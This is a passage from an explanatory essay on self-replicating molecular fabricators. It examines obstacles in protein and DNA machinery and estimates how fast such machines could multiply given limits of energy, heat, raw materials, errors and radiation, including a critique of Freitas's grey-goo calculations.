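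Smaller synthetic molecules can do some positioning. The chemist David Leigh, quoted in I-Connect007's *Scientists Create World’s First ‘Molecular Robot’ Capable of Building Molecules*, compares his team's molecular robot to one on a car assembly line. Its operators can program it to position and join components in different ways to make different products. The route requires this kind of programmable construction by an artificial molecule. But the robot's products are themselves molecules, and a bootstrapping machine would have to make working parts for another machine.

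Researchers don't agree on which of these abilities to develop first. A workshop report by the Foresight Institute (2023) proposes several quite different designs, including a printer that positions molecular blocks, a molecular "breadboard", and assembly with scanning probes. Trying several approaches makes sense when nobody knows which will work, but the range of proposals also suggests that the field has no clear next step yet.

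### Machines made of protein

Proteins offer more varied chemistry than DNA, and AI has made single proteins much easier to design, but getting many of them to form one machine is still difficult. The non-profit Speculative Technologies says that people building structures from several distinct proteins are mostly limited to modified versions of natural ones. It also says that nobody can design anything as complex as a ribosome or ATP synthase, in which many different proteins fit together and move in coordination.

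Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research, considers this the main obstacle. ARIA's *Universal Fabricators Call for proposals* (2026) says that AI has effectively solved protein folding but that "we can't yet program proteins to organize into large, multi-functional structures". Researchers also can't yet program proteins to control how minerals form. AlphaFold 2 therefore removed only one of the obstacles on Drexler's route.

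ARIA is now spending £50 million on the problem. Its *Universal Fabricators* funding notice lists 11 teams: four working on hollow optical fibres, three on separation membranes and four on magnets without rare earths. None of these products is a fabricator, despite the programme's name. The proteins are meant to act as templates that guide a mineral into shape, and the fibre teams have to remove every detectable trace of protein afterwards. Such a template can make one shape very well, but a fabricator has to make different shapes when its instructions change.

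The programme's targets show how far protein engineering is from atomic control. The teams must keep the boundary between protein and mineral smooth to within 10 nanometres, and ideally within one. Even one nanometre is ten times the error that mechanosynthesis can tolerate. ARIA also wants simulations to predict the shape of the assembled structures to within 25 percent, or ideally 10. A 10 percent error in the predicted length of a 10-nanometre arm would put its tip one nanometre out of place.

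One target is for the inside of the fibres to have a roughness below 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom, after three years. Roughness is an average over the surface, so a surface can be extremely smooth without anyone controlling where each atom goes. The targets are still ambitious, since no factory can currently mass-produce these materials. Meeting them would show that proteins can organise hard materials on a large scale, which Drexler's route needs, but not that they can place one molecule after another.

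### From soft machinery to stiff materials

The least certain step on Drexler's route comes when soft machines have to build stiff ones. Part of the difficulty is mechanical. For a round rod held at one end, engineers calculate how strongly the free end resists being pushed sideways:

stiffness = 3π*Er*⁴ ÷ 4*L*³

Here *r* is the rod's radius, *L* is its length, and *E* is the material's stiffness. For an arm ten nanometres long and four nanometres thick, with *E* at about 2 billion pascals (a plausible figure for protein), the formula gives a wobble of about 0.23 nanometres at room temperature, more than twice the tolerance. Diamond is about 500 times as stiff, so a diamond arm of the same size would wobble by only 0.01 nanometres.

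A designer could compensate by making the protein arm thicker. Doubling its thickness makes it 16 times stiffer and reduces the wobble to about 0.06 nanometres, which is within the tolerance. Softness therefore doesn't rule out the first machine if its arms are short and thick. However, such arms couldn't easily reach into tight spaces, and every joint would add some wobble.

The machine could also work with less precise arms. An enzyme doesn't need a long arm, because it holds both reacting molecules in one small pocket. In Drexler's 2015 design, the chemistry of the drifting blocks would likewise partly align them, but the machine could build only with blocks that fit together this way. The first products would probably be fairly soft too, and later machines would have to move to smaller blocks and stronger bonds.

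Chemistry may be a greater difficulty than softness. CBN's exposed carbon tool is so reactive that it would probably react with the first water molecule that touched it, and most proteins need water to hold their shape and work. A protein machine would therefore have to use gentler reactions that work in water, at least at first. Organisms make silica and bone this way, so the machine could make some fairly hard materials, but the parts would have to keep working after being dried and moved into a vacuum.

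Combining the two routes might avoid part of this. Self-assembly could produce large numbers of frames and holders, and a probe microscope could add the few parts that need strong bonds in exact places. Builders would still have to get the soft components into the vacuum undamaged and attach them to the hard ones, and the microscope would still work one transfer at a time.

ARIA's programme runs until August 2029. If it succeeds, researchers will know much more about how proteins control the growth of hard materials. But they will still have to turn a protein that shapes a whole mineral into a machine that adds one piece at a chosen site, moves to another, and adds the next.

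## How fast fabricators could multiply: energy, heat, raw materials and errors

Suppose someone has overcome these obstacles and owns a fabricator that can make all its own parts. The number of fabricators would then keep doubling until something ran short. The speed of the machinery, its supply of energy and raw materials, the heat it gave off and the errors it made would determine how long each doubling took and when doubling stopped. Laws of physics set some of these limits, and no intelligence could design its way around those, but a better design would ease many of the others.

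### Why small machines work faster

A robot arm a metre long, moving at a metre a second, takes about a second to travel its own length. An arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, takes a millionth of a second. The small arm can withstand this speed because the stress in a moving part depends on its density and the square of its speed, not on its size. A factory full of such arms would process its own weight in a millionth of the time a full-sized factory would need, for the same reason that the miniature machine shop described earlier is faster than a full-sized one. Drexler made this point in the 2003 debate with Smalley, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote.

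The tip of Drexler's proposed arm travels only a centimetre a second, but each movement covers about ten nanometres, so the arm makes a million movements a second.

The scaling rule assumes that the parts shrink along with the arm, but atoms don't shrink. If an arm places atoms one at a time, a version twice as long has eight times as many atoms and moves half as often, so it takes sixteen times as long to place as many atoms as it contains. Designers therefore want tiny arms to place atoms and larger arms to join finished parts.

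Estimates of how quickly the smallest replicators could copy themselves differ by a factor of about a thousand. Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) puts the minimum size at about 70 million atoms, including two of Drexler's arms and a simple computer, and the copying time at about 100 seconds. Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* describes a machine of ten million atoms that takes 28 hours. Hall's arm takes a million small steps a second and needs 10,000 of them to place each atom, so it places 100 atoms a second. Freitas's calculation assumes about a million atoms a second. Nobody has a working arm to measure, so either estimate could be closer to the truth.

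### The estimate in *Nanosystems*

The best-known figure comes from Drexler's 1992 book, which outlines a factory weighing about a kilogram that makes a kilogram of products in about an hour. Freitas and Merkle note that if the factory could make all of its own components, it could also copy itself in about an hour. The book's opening list of capabilities, quoted in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024), gives a more cautious doubling time of under 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. Freitas attributes to the same book a system that makes its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. An hour is a rough middle value among these figures.

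The estimate assumes a generous outside supply of power, cooling and small organic molecules in solution. Somebody else has therefore already collected the carbon and done some of the chemistry. The machinery has to sort the molecules, carry out every reaction reliably and join the results through ten stages of assembly. If one kind of part had to come from an ordinary factory, the doubling time would also depend on that factory.

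Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, filled in many of the details that Drexler had left open, such as cooling channels and spare machines. The factory would weigh 9.4 kilograms and make a four-kilogram block of diamond in three hours, so it would need about seven hours to make its own weight. Each fabricator would build a cube 200 nanometres wide. If the cube is solid diamond, it contains 1.4 billion atoms, and the fabricator would have to place about 130,000 atoms a second to finish in three hours. Phoenix assumed such a fabricator was available and designed the factory around it.

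Hall also considered the fastest factory imaginable, with about a hundred specialised assembly lines. Specialised machines speed up replication because each can be simpler and quicker than a general-purpose arm. Adding more identical arms doesn't shorten the copying time, because a replicator with twice as many arms works twice as fast but has twice as much to build. Hall calculated that a specialised factory of two trillion atoms could copy itself in two milliseconds.

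Hall expected the supply of materials, energy and instructions to stop progress only at speeds well beyond this. But power would run short sooner if machinery were made in large amounts. If making a kilogram of it takes 100 megajoules, making it in two milliseconds takes 50 billion watts, about the output of fifty large power stations. Making it in an hour takes 28,000 watts, which a building's electricity supply can provide. Somewhere between these speeds, power becomes a tighter limit than how fast the arms can move.

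### From one device to a million tonnes

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A population that starts with one billion-atom device reaches a gram after about 45 doublings, and each further million-fold increase takes another 20.

| Doubling time | To one gram | To one tonne | To a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 days | just under 3 days | 3½ days |
| 1 day | 6½ weeks | 9 weeks | 12 weeks |
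| 1 year | 45 years | 65 years | 85 years |

Making the first gram takes more than half of the time needed to reach a million tonnes. During that period the machines need very little energy or material, so only their own speed and reliability limit their growth. Shortages appear during the last ten doublings, which produce 99.9 percent of the final mass.

The builders could also change designs along the way. Hall compared three ways of getting from his slow replicator to his fast factory. One arm working alone would need over 600 years to build the factory. If the slow machines first copied themselves for 17 generations and then built the factory together, it would take three weeks. A long series of designs, each somewhat larger and twice as fast as the one before, would take about a week and a half, however many designs it contained.

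The three-week figure leaves out crowding. After 17 generations the builders would together contain about two thirds as many atoms as the factory, so they could not all reach it at once and would have to make parts separately. More importantly, Hall observes that every design in the series must be ready almost from the start. Construction would then take no longer than design, which would favour an AI that designs quickly.

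### The energy in a kilogram of carbon

Burning a kilogram of carbon releases about 33 megajoules. Turning the carbon dioxide back into solid carbon takes at least that much energy, because energy is conserved. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* reaches a similar figure when it compares the energy needed to build a product with the energy from burning the same weight of wood or coal.

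The minimum energy requirement is lower when the feedstock already contains energy. Splitting methane into carbon and hydrogen takes only about 6 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and splitting acetylene releases energy. A factory supplied with natural gas therefore has a much lower minimum than one that gets its carbon from air.

Any energy used above the minimum depends on the machine's engineering. Freitas uses 100 megajoules per kilogram, Drexler's figure for designs that make no special effort to save energy. Phoenix allowed 500 megajoules, or about 140 kilowatt-hours. Friction caused two thirds of the losses that Phoenix could estimate, and chemistry and computing caused a sixth each. Drexler has also suggested that a very refined process might waste as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. That figure covers only the energy lost as heat, so a machine that gets its carbon from the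 air must still put 33 megajoules into each kilogram of it.

### What sunlight allows

Binder's solar film would deliver 40 watts per square metre on average over day and night. Suppose a replicator gets the same from sunlight and makes diamond from carbon dioxide with no waste at all. A film of diamond one micrometre thick (a thousandth of a millimetre) weighs 3.5 grams per square metre. The time to make another film like it is

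0.0035 kg × 33,000,000 J/kg ÷ 40 W ≈ 2,900 seconds

or about 48 minutes. A layer one millimetre thick takes a thousand times as long, about 33 days. At Freitas's 100 megajoules per kilogram, the film takes nearly two and a half hours and the thicker layer about a hundred days. Solar-powered machines can therefore double in hours only if they are extremely thin, because sunlight falls on their surface while the work of copying grows with their volume.

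Binder's film weighs 100 grams per square metre. Making that weight of carbon from carbon dioxide would take at least 23 hours at this power, compared with 28 hours for the film itself. Atomic control would therefore save little time unless it also made a much lighter film strong enough to survive wind, rain and dirt.

Doubling also requires more sunlit land. The one-micrometre film would cover a square kilometre once it weighed 3.5 tonnes. After that, new layers would only shade the old ones, and production would stay at a maximum of about 105 tonnes a day. At that rate, the total would take one day to double from 105 tonnes, but a hundred days to double from 10,500 tonnes. Growth stops being exponential once the film fills the lit surface, however good the machinery is.

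The supply of carbon in the air is another limit. A cubic metre of air contains about 0.2 grams of carbon, nearly all of it in carbon dioxide, so each square metre of the thin film needs the carbon from about 17 cubic metres of air. A light breeze would supply that much in 48 minutes if the machines caught all of it. All the carbon in the air above a square metre of ground would make a diamond layer only about half a millimetre thick. Freitas lists far larger stores elsewhere, with 10 to 20 trillion tonnes of carbon in coal and more than that dissolved in the sea.

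### Waste heat

Energy that doesn't end up in the product becomes heat. Phoenix's factory would give off about 200 kilowatts, as much as a hundred electric room heaters, from a box of less than half a cubic metre. Phoenix proposed removing this heat with less than two litres a second of liquid carrying tiny capsules of ice, which absorb heat as they melt. *Nanosystems* claims that such cooling could remove 100 kilowatts from one cubic centimetre. If so, the liquid could keep a desktop factory cool, but the building would still have to get rid of the heat.

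Drag on a moving part grows with its speed, so a machine that runs twice as fast wastes about twice as much energy on each movement and gives off about four times as much heat per second. Freitas considered arms that moved a hundred times faster than Drexler's and might copy themselves in about a second, but thought this was probably unachievable.

Heat also causes mistakes because it shakes the parts. Freitas gives the example of a ten-nanometre sensor that detects a very small force. It gives a wrong reading 0.2 percent of the time at 300 kelvin (about room temperature), 3 percent at 500 kelvin and 16 percent at 1,000 kelvin. A designer who wants quick copies must therefore either reduce friction or accept more errors.

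### Scarce elements

To copy itself, a replicator needs a supply of every element it contains. The Nanofactory Collaboration expects most diamondoid machinery to use about twelve elements. Freitas compared the composition of several published designs with the elements available in living things and rock. Carbon, hydrogen and oxygen are easy to find in one or the other, but sulphur makes up as much as 8 percent of some designs and only about 0.2 percent of the human body. A machine that had to collect its sulphur from living matter could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself.

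Air is much more restrictive. It contains plenty of nitrogen and oxygen, but almost no silicon, sulphur or phosphorus. Carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen make up 91 percent of one of the published parts, but less than 40 percent of two others. Freitas thought machines made almost entirely of these four elements might be possible, but very difficult to design.

A fabricator may need a scarce element only to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle describe a proposed assembler that can make products from carbon and hydrogen alone, but needs 30 atoms each of silicon and tin, which they call a "vitamin", to make the tool tips for a new assembler. A supplier could easily provide enough tin for a billion billion new assemblers, since they would need only about six milligrams. Without a supplier, the assemblers could not multiply unless they obtained tin themselves. Conservation of atoms means that no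 machine can create the elements it needs, but a designer can choose which elements it uses, provided that the chemistry works without the missing ones.

### Copying errors, radiation and repair

The number of errors a replicator can tolerate depends on its size. Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's minimal assembler, with about 20 million atoms, could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. If each atom takes one operation, a copy then has 0.2 errors on average, and about 82 percent of copies are flawless. Even if every faulty copy is useless, each generation multiplies the number of working machines by 1.82 instead of 2, and doubling takes only about 16 percent longer.

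At the same error rate, a machine of a billion atoms would average ten faults per copy, and only about one copy in 22,000 would be perfect. To keep multiplying, it would need a lower error rate, a way to repair faults, or a design that tolerates them. Today's carbon transfers fail about 7 percent of the time, seven million times as often as the minimal assembler allows.

Drexler expects mature systems to make only one error in 10¹⁵ operations. Even then, a one-kilogram factory would contain about 50 billion faults, so large factories have to include spares. But they can avoid passing their faults on as mutations. In Phoenix's design, a central computer sends the same instructions to every production unit, and a new factory would receive the original file rather than a copy of a copy. A damaged arm could still make damaged parts, so the factory would have to check the parts it makes.

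Early machines may have particular trouble with errors. Drexler calculated in 2015 that in a fairly soft machine placing blocks a nanometre apart, heat would shift the tool to a neighbouring site less than once in 10¹⁴ attempts. But his goal for the chemistry was one failure in a million. At that rate, a solid cube 100 nanometres wide, which would contain a million blocks, would have about one fault. He also suggested that early systems might produce their own weight every day, but this doesn't mean they would double every day, because his first machines assemble themselves from specially made molecules that they might be unable to produce.

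Natural radioactivity and cosmic rays break bonds in a machine even after it is finished, and nobody can stop this completely. A block half as wide has an eighth of the volume, so radiation hits it about an eighth as often. Phoenix's blocks are small partly for this reason, and each production unit has 4,930 spare fabricators for 8,192 active ones. The spares increase the number of fabricators by 60 percent, so the factory takes longer to copy itself, but it can still grow.

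The effect of machine losses on growth depends on how many doubling times a machine lasts. Losses slow growth by about 14 percent if the average is ten doubling times, and hardly matter if it is a thousand. Replicators that double every hour could therefore still multiply quickly with working lives far too short for an ordinary factory machine.

### Joining small parts into large ones

Fabricators that each make a tiny block must also join the blocks. *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (Drexler, 2013) describes building progressively larger components. Robots could make a car from a thousand pieces, with smaller robots making each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on. Ten levels would be enough to get from molecules to the car. Phoenix used 19 levels, each joining eight blocks into one twice as wide.

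These levels would add little time. If joining two blocks takes time in proportion to their width, each level takes half as long as the next, so all the levels together take less than twice as long as the last one. The early levels involve enormous numbers of blocks, but they also have enormous numbers of small machines to join them.

Making something as awkwardly shaped as the factory itself would be harder. Phoenix's factory weighs only a little over twice as much as the diamond block it makes in one run, but it is about 300 times as bulky because most of its volume is empty space or coolant. To copy itself, it would have to make parts that unfold or that an outside machine could assemble. Phoenix argued that this was possible. Estimates based only on weight leave out this problem, which is one of engineering rather than a physical limit.

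### Freitas's free-living replicators

The longest growth times estimated in this literature are for machines that take all their supplies from their surroundings. *Engines of Creation* warned that such machines might outcompete living things, a scenario often called grey goo. Freitas tried to quantify this scenario, and thought that machines capable of it would be difficult to build and very unlikely to arise by accident.

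In one case that Freitas analysed, tiny machines float in the air, take carbon from it and run on sunlight. He calculated that each would be about half a micrometre across and copy itself in about 46 minutes. Ultraviolet light would damage the machines, so each would need a graphite shield that made up about 99 percent of its mass. A population that started from one machine would block the sunlight in about two days. It would then grow at a constant rate for another 72 days, until the carbon in the air ran out.

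The two-day estimate is too short even by Freitas's own formula. With the sunlight he assumes for noon on a cloudless day, copying would take between one and four hours, and blocking the sun would take between about three and eleven days. Nights would lengthen this. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to spread, which Freitas separately puts at about a month from a single starting point at average wind speeds. The 72-day estimate is too short because Freitas seems to have treated carbon dioxide's share of the air by volume as its share by weight, which makes the amount of carbon about a third too low. Correcting this gives about 107 days.

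In a separate case, the machines use living matter as both their carbon source and their fuel, and heat limits their speed. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Freitas calculated that converting all living matter would take about 20 months if the average temperature rose by no more than 4°C, and about seven months if it reached 27°C. The conversion could go faster, but the planet would get hotter.

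Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that the result depended on assuming 100 megajoules per kilogram. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Freitas's own figures support the shorter time even without more efficient machines. He estimates that burning all living matter would release about 10²³ joules, but in his calculation the last doubling alone releases five times that much from only half of the living matter. Energy conservation allows at most about a tenth of the heat he used, which reduces 20 months to about two months and seven months to about three weeks.

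*If Anyone Builds It* cites Freitas for the claim that solar-powered machines using air as raw material could block sunlight within three days and also consume all living matter. Freitas's paper treats these as separate cases. The machines that block sunlight use air, while the ones that consume living matter take months.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a fair criticism of the shield in their final footnote. Freitas followed *Nanosystems* in assuming that a single broken bond would disable a machine. That assumption was cautious in a book about what engineers could build, but not in a paper about how fast replicators could possibly grow. Copying time in his formula is proportional to the machine's width, so removing the shield entirely would cut copying time from two days to about half a day.

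Despite this criticism, the machine would still need some shielding. By the same formula, an unshielded machine that absorbed all the ultraviolet reaching it would have about 450,000 bonds broken while making one copy. If a machine could tolerate a thousand broken bonds instead of one, the two days would fall only to about a day and a half, because a slightly thinner shield lets through much more light.

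Yudkowsky and Soares correctly conclude that Freitas's figures give neither an upper nor a lower bound, since his errors go in both directions. They suggest that the true limit for consuming the biosphere, starting from one replicator, might be anywhere from three hours to thirty days. Three hours is not believable, because the machines would have to travel 20,000 kilometres to the far side of the Earth at more than five times the speed of sound. The wind would take about thirty days to carry them that far.

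### A factory with a supply of power and feedstock

A company or an AI that wanted to make things would have little reason to use free-living machines. Hall argued that replicators floating separately, as bacteria do, are inefficient. If the machines stay attached to a shared framework that delivers materials and instructions, no single machine needs to be able to copy itself, and each can be simpler.

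| Need | Factory with a supply | Free-living replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | electricity, plus the energy already in the feedstock | sunlight, or living matter |
| Carbon | concentrated gas or liquid | 0.2 grams per cubic metre of air, or living matter |
| Scarce elements | small deliveries | whatever it can find nearby |
| Heat | pumped coolant | loss to the surrounding air |
| Protection | a sealed building | a shield that every copy must carry |

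The factory can start much faster, but it depends on industries that don't double every hour. Suppose a one-kilogram factory doubles its mass every hour and uses 100 megajoules to build each new kilogram. It needs 28 kilowatts at first. After ten hours, a tonne of machinery needs 28 megawatts, about the output of a small power station. After twenty hours, a thousand tonnes need 28 gigawatts. After thirty hours, the machinery would need 28 trillion watts, more than the roughly 20 trillion that humanity uses in all. A shortage of electricity would therefore end the hourly doubling within about a day, even if there were enough feedstock.

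To keep growing, the factory would have to build its own power supply. At 40 watts per square metre, each kilogram of machinery that doubled hourly would need about 700 square metres of solar film. Even if the film were only a micrometre thick, it would weigh 2.4 kilograms, and the whole system would take nearly three and a half hours to make its own weight. Wiring and energy storage would lengthen this considerably, as they did in Binder's design. Once the factory is large, Binder's guess of several days for a power supply built with atomic precision is therefore a more plausible doubling time than an hour. Doubling every several days would still be about a hundred times faster than the yearly doubling expected of the first robot factories.
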